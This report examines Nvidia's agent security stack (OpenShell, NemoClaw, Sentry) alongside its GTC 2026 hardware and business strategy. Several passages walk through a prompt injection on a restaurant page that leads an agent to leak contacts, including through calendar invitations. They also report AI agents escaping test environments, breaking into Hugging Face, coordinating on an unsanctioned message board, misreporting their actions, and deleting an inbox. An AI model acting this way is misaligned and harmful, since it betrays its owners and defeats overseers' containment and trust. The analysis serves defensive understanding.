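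The usual setup for OpenShell's "privacy router" asks the owner to pick one provider. If that provider is in the cloud and the owner sets up nothing further, the note that Maria is vegetarian is sent there with the rest of the context. The router's name suggests software that sorts requests by how sensitive they are, and OpenShell can do something like this. In June, SecurityBrief US reported that OpenShell could send queries to local models according to the user's privacy settings, and mask personal information before a request went to the cloud.

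The model generates a calendar tool call for next week's entries, and OpenClaw runs the tool. When the tool tries to connect to the calendar service, the policy engine checks both the destination and the program making the connection. Both match the policy, so the connection goes through. If a different program had tried to reach the calendar service, OpenShell would have blocked the connection.

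Wednesday is free, so the agent searches for restaurants and tries to open the first one's website, which isn't on the list of approved addresses. OpenShell intercepts the attempt and shows it to the owner, who can approve or refuse the address, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Blockchain News reports that the agent can also propose a change to the policy, but a person makes the final decision.

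NemoClaw's list of permitted sites is awkward for a personal assistant. In April, Nvidia gave the default list as its own and Anthropic's model services, GitHub, OpenClaw's sites, npm (a public library of code) and Telegram. That would suit a programmer whose agent fetches code from a few familiar places. But nobody can list in advance every restaurant an agent might look up, so suggesting three restaurants could require three approvals. OpenShell handles approvals in a terminal window, while the person planning dinner is probably on a phone. The setup program offers three levels of access, Restricted, Balanced and Open, and an owner who gets tired of approving restaurants may well choose Open.

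Suppose the second restaurant's page hides a prompt injection, and the model tries to send the owner's contacts to another address. OpenShell finds no match for the address, blocks the connection and records the attempt. If the owner refuses to approve the address, the contacts aren't sent. But an owner who has just approved two unfamiliar addresses might approve a third without looking closely.

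The owner picks a restaurant, and the model sends a request to add a calendar entry. The calendar service is already on the list, so OpenShell lets the request through without anyone's approval. It doesn't check whether Wednesday is the right day or whether the owner wanted an entry. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes a stricter design for companies, in which a person must approve any action that changes something, each user has a separate virtual machine, and the logs go to a central store. At home, the owner could turn on OpenClaw's own approval prompts, but these depend on software that runs inside the sandbox, where the agent might be able to interfere with it.

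OpenClaw confirms the dinner on WhatsApp. OpenShell keeps what NVIDIA calls a full audit trail, so the owner can later check which connections OpenShell allowed and which it refused.

### Limits outside the model

The owner could have told the agent never to share the contacts. That instruction would have gone into the context beside the restaurant's hidden text, and the model would have had to work out which to follow. Models usually get this right. But an instruction may drop out of a long conversation when OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary, and sometimes the model doesn't follow it, as Summer Yue found when her agent deleted her inbox.

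NVIDIA places OpenShell's enforcement outside the agent's process, where nothing the model writes can influence it. When a program tries to reach an address, OpenShell checks whether the policy allows it, without having to interpret the hidden text. An attacker can keep rewording that text until the model obeys, but this won't change which addresses the policy allows. The attacker would have to persuade the owner to allow the address, use a route the policy already permits, or find a flaw in OpenShell.

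These limits also help when there is no attacker. A model that misunderstands a request might try to tidy up the whole disk instead of one folder, but the limits would keep it inside the workspace.

### What a sandbox lets through

Nvidia has claimed too much for this design. In a post republished by the technology reseller WWT, it says that an agent cannot override policies "or leak credentials or private data, even if compromised". The claim about policies is reasonable as long as OpenShell has no serious flaw. So is the claim about credentials, provided that OpenShell holds them and the owner hasn't left copies in the workspace. But any agent that can read private data and contact other people can leak that data.

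An agent could leak data through calendar access alone. An attacker could hide instructions on a restaurant's web page for the agent to invite a stranger to a dinner and copy the owner's contacts into the invitation's notes. When the calendar tool connected to the calendar service to send the invitation, OpenShell would allow it because both the program and the address are approved. Some of the addresses NemoClaw allows by default, including those for GitHub and Telegram, raise the same problem because these services accept data as well as supply it.

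An agent can also do harm without sending data anywhere. An agent that sorts email uses the same service to read messages and to delete them, so a list of permitted addresses wouldn't have saved Yue's inbox, but a credential that allowed reading and not deleting would have. Limiting what an agent's accounts can do can often protect an owner more than adding network rules. A calendar account that can't invite outsiders would likewise stop the leak in the dinner example.

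Other companies sell software that tries to judge the action itself. SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a system with two Nemotron models that assess what an agent is about to do, so the customer can allow, flag or block it. Such a system might detect that a dinner invitation doesn't need forty phone numbers. But an attacker could try to mislead these language models too, so the system makes sense as an addition to fixed limits but would be a poor replacement for them.

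### The flaws of August 2026

On 25 August, Nvidia fixed a flaw in the way NemoClaw set up its own model server. The flaw, CVE-2026-65105, let a remote attacker use the server without logging in, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026). It was rated 8.1 out of 10, or high severity, and could leak information or make a service stop working. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reports that it affected NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25 and that an attacker could also alter the model an agent used.

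The model server ran outside OpenShell's controls, so OpenShell could have enforced every rule correctly while the agent relied on a model that someone had tampered with. The network and file limits would still have restricted the agent, but it could have misused anything the policy allowed. The flaw affected people who ran the model on their own computer, which is the setup an owner would choose for privacy.

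OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65098* (2026) describes another NemoClaw flaw that Nvidia fixed that day, which might have let an attacker run code or change data. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) urged people to update and named multiple versions of both NemoClaw and OpenShell. When OpenCVE published its records, neither NemoClaw flaw was on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

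Flaws like these are normal in software five months old, and it is a good sign that people are looking for them. But we can't tell from them how often the sandbox stops an attack. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of OpenShell comparable to the Xidian University team's test of OpenClaw. That team could repeat its 205 cases with NemoClaw switched on, and add some with instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Counting the ordinary tasks that fail because of the sandbox would be just as useful, since owners tend to switch off protection that gets in their way.

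### The Open Agent Safety Platform

Over the summer, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

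The incident shows that a determined agent may search for gaps in its isolation, and that specialists can believe an environment is closed when it isn't. NemoClaw's users face the same risks, particularly if they have approved many addresses over time. The incident doesn't show that NemoClaw would fail, because those agents weren't running in it. They were also working on a cybersecurity test, which is very different from an everyday task such as booking a table.

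Nvidia responded within days. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) reported on 28 July that Dell, CrowdStrike, Adobe and Hugging Face had joined Nvidia in a group to develop and share security tools. On 28 September, Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which adds a second layer of protection, called Sentry, to OpenShell.

Sentry monitors agents and can quarantine one that misbehaves. It runs on BlueField-4, a networking processor separate from the main processor where the agent and OpenShell run. If an agent broke out of the sandbox and took control of the main processor, it might be able to turn OpenShell off, but Sentry would still be running on BlueField-4.

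In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems for data centres, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the language model (NVIDIA, 2026). An escaped agent still needs the model to decide what to do next, so Sentry could stop it by cutting that connection. However, a program the agent had already started on someone else's computer might keep running.

*Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026) reports the company's claim about Sentry's speed. Speed would matter a great deal against an agent scanning hundreds of computers. Recognising bad behaviour is harder than reacting to it quickly, and in the calendar example Sentry would have only an ordinary-looking invitation as evidence. It might do better if it can compare the invitation with the agent's earlier steps, since Nvidia designed it to link model requests, policy decisions and tool use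 in one record.

Nvidia also wants companies to give agents more authority as their reasoning becomes more visible. A monitor that can read an agent's reasoning might catch a permitted action taken for a bad reason, which an address list cannot do. But Nvidia mentions in its post that some of the agents in the summer's incidents misreported what they had done, so written reasoning may not always be reliable.

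People who run OpenClaw at home get little from Sentry, because BlueField-4 is designed for data centres. They can still use OpenShell, which is free.

Justin Boitano, Nvidia's vice president of enterprise AI, said of the Hugging Face incident that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if laboratories had used it for their tests, though he added "from what we know", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026). He may well be right, since the agents would also have had to get past a second barrier on separate hardware. But no one has rerun the incident with the platform in place. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the claim, because it was selling the platform and had agreed earlier that month to buy Hugging Face for a reported $12.9 billion.

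More than 100 companies were using the system at its launch, by Nvidia's count. Wright lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Palantir and OpenClaw among them. This adoption is a good sign that large companies found the design worth trying, but it gives little indication of how many attacks the system has stopped.

Boitano also said, according to the Associated Press, that developers can use OpenShell for formal verification that an agent has "enough authority to do its job and no more". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, for example that no rule in a policy lets the agent reach the tax folder. Someone still has to decide what the job requires, such as whether an agent that arranges dinner needs the owner's whole contact list or only Maria's number. The proof would be valid even if that decision were wrong.

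Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made a similar point in a later version of the story by Chan and D'Innocenzio (2026). He called the platform a "step in the right direction" and said the field needed more protection around the model. But he said traditional security methods can't yet solve some problems, including how to choose a good security policy. Companies have struggled for decades to do this for human employees, who often keep access to files long after changing jobs. Choosing a policy for an agent is harder because its owner may want it to arrange a dinner on Monday and a house sale on Tuesday.

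### Huang on containment since September

By September, Huang was offering containment as the main answer to rogue agents in general. Wright reports that he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* "the containment wasn't good enough" in the summer's incidents. He treated alignment, making models act as people intend, as a longer-term problem. He said "we have to shut the labs down" if agents could not be contained.

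He was more confident in October. He told *Fortune* that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far, and he called the technology "completely in our control". Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*, contrasts him with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had said the world might have to accept some major hacks and scams in return for AI's benefits. Huang's standard of no incidents is the better one to aim for, but his claim of complete control is hard to defend because Nvidia had fixed a high-severity flaw in NemoClaw seven weeks before the interview.

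That month he endorsed OpenClaw again, this time as a foundation for robotics. *Nvidia backs OpenClaw, putting robotics potential, agent security in focus* (Liang, 2026) reports that his remarks drew attention to behavioural drift, in which an agent gradually departs from what its owner intended. Nvidia's remedies were sandboxing, permissions, monitoring and hardware controls. Monitoring is the most relevant to drift, because an agent can drift a long way without breaking a rule. A robot would also need physical limits, such as caps on force and speed, because a network policy doesn't control how a robot's arm moves.

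Huang and NVIDIA both support their case with the history of the web browser. In the early days of the consumer internet, a website could infect a visitor's PC. Browsers later began to isolate each page so that a bad one couldn't reach the rest of the computer. NVIDIA calls OpenShell the "browser tab" model applied to agents. The comparison is good because browsers became much safer without anyone having to make website developers honest.

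Nvidia's September post exaggerates, though, when it describes Amazon and Google as built on a layer of trust that included isolated tabs. Google introduced a browser with sandboxed tabs in 2008, when Amazon was 14 years old and Google was already one of the largest companies on the web. Online shopping grew while browsers were still fairly unsafe, and OpenClaw has spread in much the same way.

As with browsers, containment has limits. Isolating tabs didn't end phishing, in which a fake website persuades someone to type in a password. The page stays in its tab and the browser works as designed, but the criminal still gets into the bank account. An agent that sends its owner's contacts in a calendar invitation has made the same kind of mistake. Agents are also harder to isolate than web pages because they are of little use without access to email and calendars, which a page showing the weather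 forecast doesn't need.

By December, Huang was putting more weight on testing. On 2 December, at Nvidia's GTC event in Washington, he said that agents should have only minimum permissions and be monitored continuously, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C*. He also called for tests before release in which "red teams" attack and "blue teams" defend a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real system. This is more cautious than telling people that the technology is completely under control, because it assumes that some defences will fail and that it is better to find out in a simulation. Nvidia could start by testing NemoClaw this way and publishing how many attacks got through.

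## What Nvidia offered for agents at GTC 2026

Nvidia offered chips, software and open models for almost every part of an agent's work, and NemoClaw was a small part of the range. Huang justified the range by saying that agents need vastly more computing than chatbots. Nvidia's sales since March are broadly consistent with that claim, but he got his figure of a millionfold rise in demand by multiplying two rough estimates. The main hardware arrived roughly when he said it would, and Nemotron 4, the next generation of Nvidia's language models, is due in early 2027.

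### The millionfold rise

Huang described the progress toward AI agents in three steps. The first was ChatGPT, which answered questions by writing new text. The second was OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Huang said these models were only a little larger but used many more tokens, both to read background material and to think. The third was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads files, writes code, tests it and tries again. According to Nvidia's transcript, Huang said every software engineer at Nvidia now worked with at least one such agent.

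Tokens add up quickly, as these invented but realistic numbers show. A short question to a chatbot and its answer might take 400 tokens, while a reasoning model could use 4,000 on the same question. A programming agent that calls its model 100 times, with 40,000 tokens of context each time, uses 4 million, or 10,000 times as many as the chatbot. Arranging dinner with Maria might take only three calls of about 4,000 tokens each, or 12,000 in total, which is still 30 times as many as the chatbot.

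Huang said that the computing needed for the work had gone up by roughly 10,000 times in two years and that usage had probably gone up by 100 times. He multiplied the two:

10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000

The multiplication is correct, but both inputs are estimates, and Huang gave no source for either. He called the result "the feeling that we all have".

The first number is also a problem, because Huang's calculation works only if the average task needs 10,000 times as much computing as before. An increase that large is believable for a long programming job compared with a short chat. But if one task in a hundred has grown that much and the other 99 haven't changed, the average task needs about 101 times as much computing. With 100 times the usage, total demand has then risen about 10,000 times, a hundredth of Huang's figure.

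His hardware figures also show that the millionfold figure can't describe tokens that people received. Later in the speech he said that Nvidia's new machines would raise the token output of a one-gigawatt data centre by 350 times in two years. Even if every data centre had already been using those machines, the industry would have needed about 2,900 times as much electricity to produce a million times as many tokens, and its electricity use grew by nothing close to that. At most, the millionfold figure describes the tokens people would have used if computing had been unlimited and cheap.

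### A trillion dollars through 2027

Huang's sales forecast has held up much better. He said he had earlier seen $500 billion of "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" through 2026 for Blackwell and Rubin, Nvidia's current and next generations of AI chips. He now saw at least $1 trillion through 2027, and said he was certain demand would be much higher.

NVIDIA's live blog described this demand as $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027. Demand may not become revenue, since customers can delay or cancel orders, but so far the revenue has come in. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $96.2 billion the quarter before. The company expects $130 billion in the current quarter, give or take 3 per cent, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026). The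 title refers to Huang's resignation as chief executive in November. His interim successor, the finance chief Colette Kress, raised the growth forecast for the following fiscal year from 70 to 75 per cent, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026).

Those three quarters come to $342 billion, and growth of 75 per cent would add at least $598 billion the year after. That makes $940 billion in seven quarters, without counting 2025 or the first quarter of the current fiscal year. About 7 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from outside the data centre, but the uncounted quarters should more than make up for that, so Huang's figure of $1 trillion was too low if Kress's forecast is right.

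It is harder to tell how much of this money comes from agents. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that Nvidia doesn't report training and inference separately. Huang also said that the five largest cloud companies account for 60 per cent of Nvidia's business, and that they use some of the chips for their own search engines and recommendations. The sales show enormous demand for AI computing, and agents are probably a growing part of it, but nobody outside Nvidia can calculate their share.

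### Hardware for each part of an agent's work

Nvidia uses the name Vera Rubin for both its main AI computer and a platform of seven chips in five kinds of rack. Huang explained the platform by following what an agent does.

| What the agent needs | Nvidia product | What the product is |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads the context and decides on the next step | Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs) that work as one |
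| Answers with very little waiting | Groq 3 LPX | A rack of chips made only for inference |
| Tools, such as a web browser | Vera CPU | A general-purpose processor |
| Memory and storage | BlueField-4 STX | A storage system for data that the model has to reach quickly |

The first two products run the language model. Nvidia sells separate chips for this because reading a prompt and writing an answer make different demands on a computer.

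A language model consists mostly of parameters, which the chip has to fetch from memory to process a token. When the model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them together, fetching each parameter once for the whole batch. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits this stage, which engineers call prefill.

The model writes its answer, or decodes, one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again. In the dinner example, the model could read a context of 4,000 tokens in a single pass, but it would need 100 passes to write a tool call of 100 tokens. Each pass involves little arithmetic and a lot of fetching, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

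A provider can use its hardware more efficiently by answering many users at once, because each read from memory then serves all of them, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. Huang said that designing for high volume and designing for quick responses are "enemies of each other".

The two chips are at opposite ends of this trade-off. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory. A Groq chip has half a gigabyte, but that memory is on the chip itself, so data barely has to travel. Software also works out in advance exactly when each piece of data will arrive, so the chip doesn't have to organise the work as it runs. *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* (Peddie, 2026) links this predictable timing to interactive work with agents.

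The drawback of Groq's chips is their small memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Four Rubin GPUs could hold it, but it would fill 2,000 Groq chips and leave no room for the conversation. Huang said this had kept Groq from reaching the mainstream.

Nvidia's solution is to split the work between a Vera Rubin rack and a Groq rack, using its Dynamo program. The Vera Rubin rack processes the prompt and handles attention, the part of decoding that uses the earlier text and needs plenty of memory. The Groq rack does the rest of the decoding, passing each new token through the model's fixed parameters. Huang called Dynamo an "operating system for AI factories" about 15 minutes before he compared OpenClaw with Windows, so he evidently uses the term freely.

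Huang said that adding Groq raised output 35-fold at the fastest and most expensive level of service. He recommended that data centres that mostly produce tokens in bulk buy only Vera Rubin, and that those with a lot of programming work add Groq to perhaps a quarter of their capacity.

That advice makes sense. A programmer who waits for an agent to write 10,000 tokens waits 100 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but only ten seconds at 1,000. Someone whose OpenClaw agent goes through the calendar on Sunday evening gains nothing from the extra speed, because nobody is waiting for the result. A claw appeals largely because it works while its owner does something else, so Groq suits coding agents better than the personal agents Huang was promoting.

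**The Vera CPU** runs the tools that agents use. When an agent opens a restaurant's website, for example, it uses an ordinary browser running on an ordinary processor. Huang said people put up with slow software, but an agent should have tools that are as fast as possible. Nvidia therefore designed Vera to be quick at jobs whose steps must run in order. He said it did twice as much work per watt as any other CPU, but cited no outside test. He expected to sell billions of dollars' worth of Vera CPUs on their own. A faster processor should certainly help an agent that compiles code all day, but it would help less with the dinner request, where most of the delay probably comes from the restaurant's server.

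**BlueField-4 STX** addresses a different cause of delay. As a model reads, it produces intermediate results for every token, which the computer stores in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. In a long session the cache can outgrow the GPU's memory, so Nvidia offers fast storage nearby to hold it. The system uses the same BlueField-4 processor that runs Nvidia's Sentry monitor.

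Caching is another reason to doubt the factor of 10,000. The hypothetical programming agent sends its model 40,000 tokens a hundred times, but most of that text is the same each time. If the provider caches the repeated text, the model has to process only the new part, and the task needs far less computing than processing all 4 million tokens would.

### What the tokens might cost

Huang expects token prices to vary with the quality of the model and the speed of the answer. His chart showed a free tier and tiers at $3, $6 and $45 per million tokens. He also imagined a premium service at $150 for urgent work or long research. These figures were illustrations, not Nvidia's prices, since cloud companies and model developers decide what to charge.

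Huang gave the example of a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day at the top price of $150 per million. That would cost $7,500 a day, which he said was "not even a thing" for a research team.

Later he proposed giving every Nvidia engineer an annual token budget. He said they would earn a few hundred thousand dollars in base pay, and he would give them tokens worth about half that on top. For an engineer with a base salary of $300,000, the budget would be $150,000 a year. The table shows how far that would go at 50 million tokens a day, the rate used in the other example.

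| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year of 250 working days | Working days that $150,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $150 | $37,500 | 1,000 |
| $6 | $300 | $75,000 | 500 |
| $45 | $2,250 | $562,500 | 67 |
| $150 | $7,500 | $1,875,000 | 20 |

The two proposals conflict at the top price, because the budget would run out after four working weeks. At $6, it would last two years. An engineer with this budget would presumably use cheap tokens for most work and save the expensive ones for urgent problems.

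Huang said the tokens would make engineers ten times as productive. A token budget of half an engineer's base pay raises the cost of that engineer by at most half, so a gain of only 50 per cent in useful work would cover it. He gave no measurements for either figure. He said applicants in Silicon Valley had begun to ask how many tokens came with a job, which suggests that engineers value them.

People who pay for their own tokens would see these prices differently. The OpenClaw agent that got stuck overnight and used two million tokens would have cost its owner $6 at $3 per million tokens and $300 at $150 per million.

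Huang also used the tiers to argue for buying new hardware. He described a hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre that gave a quarter of its power to each of four tiers, and said it would earn five times as much with Vera Rubin as with Blackwell. He added that such a building costs about $40 billion before any computers are installed, so a slow chip could be a bad buy even if a rival gave it away.

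The point about the building is good, because the owner has to pay for it whatever is inside. The fivefold revenue is less certain, because it depends on customers buying all the extra tokens at the old prices. Huang called tokens a commodity, and the price of a commodity usually falls when producers can make much more of it. He also boasted of how quickly Nvidia was cutting the cost of a token. The research firm SemiAnalysis had found that Blackwell produced 50 times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation, while Nvidia had claimed only 35 times as many. If competing data centres all buy the faster machines, much of the benefit may go to the people who use the tokens.

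### The Agent Toolkit and its partners

Nvidia's software for agents is called Agent Toolkit. Its best-known part is OpenShell, the runtime that NemoClaw uses to confine an agent. Huang said that business software companies were working with Nvidia to integrate the toolkit, the NemoClaw design and Nvidia's open models. He said there were "so many" of these companies but didn't list them.

By December, some of these partnerships had led to products. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) describes Arc, a desktop agent that the business software company ServiceNow built on OpenShell from the start. Arc relies on OpenShell to enforce its rules on the user's computer. It also uses Nvidia's NeMo Switchyard, which can send a question to a small, cheap model first, then to a larger one if necessary.

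Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has done less with Nvidia's software. It planned to add OpenShell, only as a beta, to the Windows version of its local agent platform, Portable Computer, in the first week of December. That was almost nine months after Huang praised the company's agent on stage. The term "partner" evidently covers both companies that have built products around Nvidia's software and companies that are about to test it.

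Neither example depends on OpenClaw. ServiceNow and Perplexity both have agents of their own and took from Nvidia the part that restricts them.

### Nemotron 3 and the leaderboard

Nvidia's Nemotron models are open, so a company can download one, run it on its own machines and train it further on its own data. Nemotron is one of six families of open models that Nvidia presented at GTC. The others cover subjects such as robotics, self-driving cars, biology and weather.

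Huang showed a leaderboard of models running in OpenClaw, with Nemotron 3 among them. He pointed to the top three, called them the best models in the world and concluded that Nvidia was "at the frontier". But he didn't name the benchmark or give the scores, and it isn't clear from his words whether Nemotron was one of the three or close behind them. This makes the slide weak evidence of how well Nemotron works in OpenClaw. LangChain's test in July was more informative about Nemotron, although it used a different harness.

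In March, Huang said the forthcoming Nemotron 3 Ultra would be the best base model ever created. Other developers use a base model as the starting point for their own training, so a test of finished agents doesn't settle whether he was right.

### The Nemotron Coalition

Huang also announced a group of companies that would help Nvidia develop Nemotron 4. He named eight members:

- **Black Forest Labs**, which makes image models
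- **Cursor**, which makes a programming tool
- **LangChain**
- **Mistral**, a French model developer
- **Perplexity**
- **Reflection**, an American model developer
- **Sarvam**, an Indian model developer
- **Thinking Machines**, the laboratory led by Mira Murati

Cursor and LangChain could help because they see where agents fail at real work, and Sarvam because it knows Indian languages much better than most American laboratories do. NVIDIA said in a press release on 1 December that Nemotron 4 draws on the members' data, expertise and "domain intelligence", and that cybersecurity companies have since joined. A member could contribute a great deal or very little and still fit that description.

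Coalition members can still compete with Nemotron. Delgado's post recommends Thinking Machines' own open model, Inkling 2 Mini, alongside Nvidia's. The Coalition looks more like a research partnership than an agreement to adopt one standard model.

### What has shipped since March

| Product | What Huang said in March | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | In full production, with a first rack running at Microsoft | Shipped, and running at five cloud companies |
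| Groq 3 LPX | Would ship in about the third quarter | In full production since August |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Still to come | Available by July |
| Nemotron 4 | In preparation, with no date | First model due in early 2027 |

Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the period. Blackwood says CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius have racks in operation, but notes that Nvidia hasn't said how many it shipped. Huang's claim of "full production" in March was a little misleading, because Nvidia started to count shipments only in the quarter from late July to October.

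The Groq 3 LPX reached full production on Huang's schedule. On 24 August, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that full production had begun. *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX量产* (樊, 2026), a Chinese report, puts the price of the Groq deal at $20 billion and calls it Nvidia's largest acquisition, although Huang said in March that Nvidia had acquired the team and licensed the technology. According to the same report, Nvidia says that cloud companies can charge extra for fast tokens. Huang's upper price tiers are based on this idea, and sales of Groq racks over the next year should show how many customers will pay extra for speed.

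Nvidia has released the models in smaller steps. Dotson (2026) reported in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* that the company added to the Nemotron family in October. In November, Nvidia introduced Nemotron for Science, which helps researchers build specialised agents on the Nemotron 3.5 Super VL model.

Nvidia then presented Nemotron 4 at its GTC event in Washington on 1 December. The first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in early 2027, and versions called Ultra and Lightning will follow, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *輝達發表新一代AI模型Nemotron 4 推論吞吐量最高達5倍、明年初登場* (2026). We can't call this a delay, because Huang gave no date in March. Some coverage described the presentation as a launch, including Martindale's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (2026).

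The press release may have added to the confusion. Its summary says in the present tense that Nemotron 4 Super generates tokens five times faster, but the text below says the model is "slated to deliver" that efficiency. The Taiwanese report gives the gain as up to five times. Until Nvidia releases the model, outside developers can't check its speed or whether its answers are as good as those of larger models.

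In Washington, Nvidia announced another model, Nemotron 3.5 Decision, that may matter more for everyday agents. It makes quick choices for an agent so that a larger model doesn't have to, which Nvidia says speeds agents up and uses less computing. For example, an agent that watches the family inbox has to decide whether each message is from the school, and a small model could probably do that.

Nemotron 3.5 Decision and Switchyard both reduce the computing that a task needs, which is the first of the two numbers Huang multiplies. The second is usage. Nvidia can sell these products without reducing demand for computing as long as usage grows faster than the computing per task falls. If better routing halves the computing behind each task, people have to give their agents twice as many tasks to keep demand the same.

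## Why Nvidia backed an agent platform it does not own

Nvidia earns money when people run AI agents, whichever program they use, so it didn't need to own one. It had more to gain from making a free, popular program acceptable to companies. This is probably the main reason it supported OpenClaw, but it is an inference. Nvidia's stated reasons are safety, privacy and a common base for the industry, and it doesn't appear to have attributed any sales to OpenClaw.

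### The reported rival

In the week before Huang's speech, Ars Technica's *Nvidia is reportedly planning its own open source OpenClaw competitor* (2026) relayed a Wired report, based on people familiar with Nvidia's plans, that the company was pitching an open-source agent platform called NemoClaw to Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. The NemoClaw that Nvidia launched on 16 March installs OpenClaw, and Huang said his engineers had worked on it with Steinberger.

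Much of the report was right, including the name, the open code and the focus on business customers. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia preparing open-source platform for enterprise AI agents, report says* (2026) added that software companies could use the platform whether or not their products ran on Nvidia chips, which also fits what Nvidia released. But the report was wrong to present the platform as a rival to OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly building its own AI agent to compete with OpenClaw* repeated that claim in its headline, while heise online's *Nvidia developing AI agent platform "NemoClaw"* called the platform only "reminiscent of OpenClaw".

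The report was probably imprecise. Nvidia is unlikely to have changed its plans in the last few days. On 11 March, a day after The Next Web's *NVIDIA is reportedly building an enterprise AI agent platform* (2026) covered the story, Nvidia was already inviting visitors on its live blog to build their own claw. Fitting a new runtime to OpenClaw with Steinberger's help would also have taken longer than a week. Nvidia may have planned its own harness earlier in the winter and dropped the idea, in which case Wired's sources could have been describing the old plan. Nvidia has given no public account that would settle this.

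Someone who saw NemoClaw at a sales meeting could easily have mistaken it for a complete alternative to OpenClaw, because one command installs it and gives the user a working agent. Even after the launch, Constellation Research wrote that the project "aims to replicate OpenClaw for the enterprise".

### Stated and inferred reasons

Huang said on stage that NVIDIA backed OpenClaw because companies needed a secure, private version of it and the whole industry needed an open base to build on. In a post from the same week, NVIDIA added that users were worried about the cost of tokens, which they could avoid by running a model on their own computer. By December the company was emphasising faster tools for agents and stronger governance, according to its press release.

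| Reason for backing OpenClaw | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|
| Make agents safe and private enough for companies | Stated |
| Give the industry a common open base | Stated |
| Spare users the cost of cloud tokens | Stated |
| Increase demand for data-centre chips | Inferred |
| Sell desktop computers for agents | Partly stated, since Nvidia advertises the computers for this use |
| Depend less on a few large customers | Inferred |

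The last reason is that some of the biggest AI companies, which buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips, also design their own. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Huang about Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI had said was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang replied that he expected the laboratories to remain customers for a very long time, and pointed out that about half of Nvidia's data-centre business came from smaller clouds, governments and other companies, which don't buy custom chips. A free harness that works with any model helps these customers run their own agents without depending entirely on OpenAI or Google.

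Owning a harness would also have meant competing with the companies Nvidia supplies, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all sell agents. Kress made a similar point about cloud computing on the August call, saying Nvidia didn't own a cloud and was a "neutral partner" to those who did.

A harness isn't especially hard to make. Steinberger told the GTC audience that he had waited from May to November for a large lab to build one, then "vibed it into existence" himself, according to Constellation Research. If one programmer could do that, competitors could soon have copied any harness Nvidia built.

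### Free software and paid chips

Economists call two products **complements** when people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Agent software and computing are complements because an agent runs inference at every step.

An invented example shows Nvidia's incentive to back free agent software. Each agent uses $10 of computing a month, and $4 of this eventually reaches Nvidia through the chips a cloud company buys. If the software costs $20 a month, 2,000 people run an agent and Nvidia receives $8,000 a month. If it is free, 8,000 people run one and Nvidia receives $32,000.

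| Per month | Software costs $20 | Software is free |
|---|---|---|
| People running an agent | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Spending on software | $40,000 | $0 |
| Spending on computing | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia's income from chips | $8,000 | $32,000 |

Nvidia earns $32,000 from chips when the software is free, four times the $8,000 it earns when users pay for the software. But if Nvidia had sold the software itself, it would also have earned $40,000 from those sales, for a total of $48,000. Free software is therefore better for Nvidia only if it couldn't have collected that $40,000. By March 2026 it almost certainly couldn't have, because OpenClaw was already free and few people would have paid $20 a month for a similar program.

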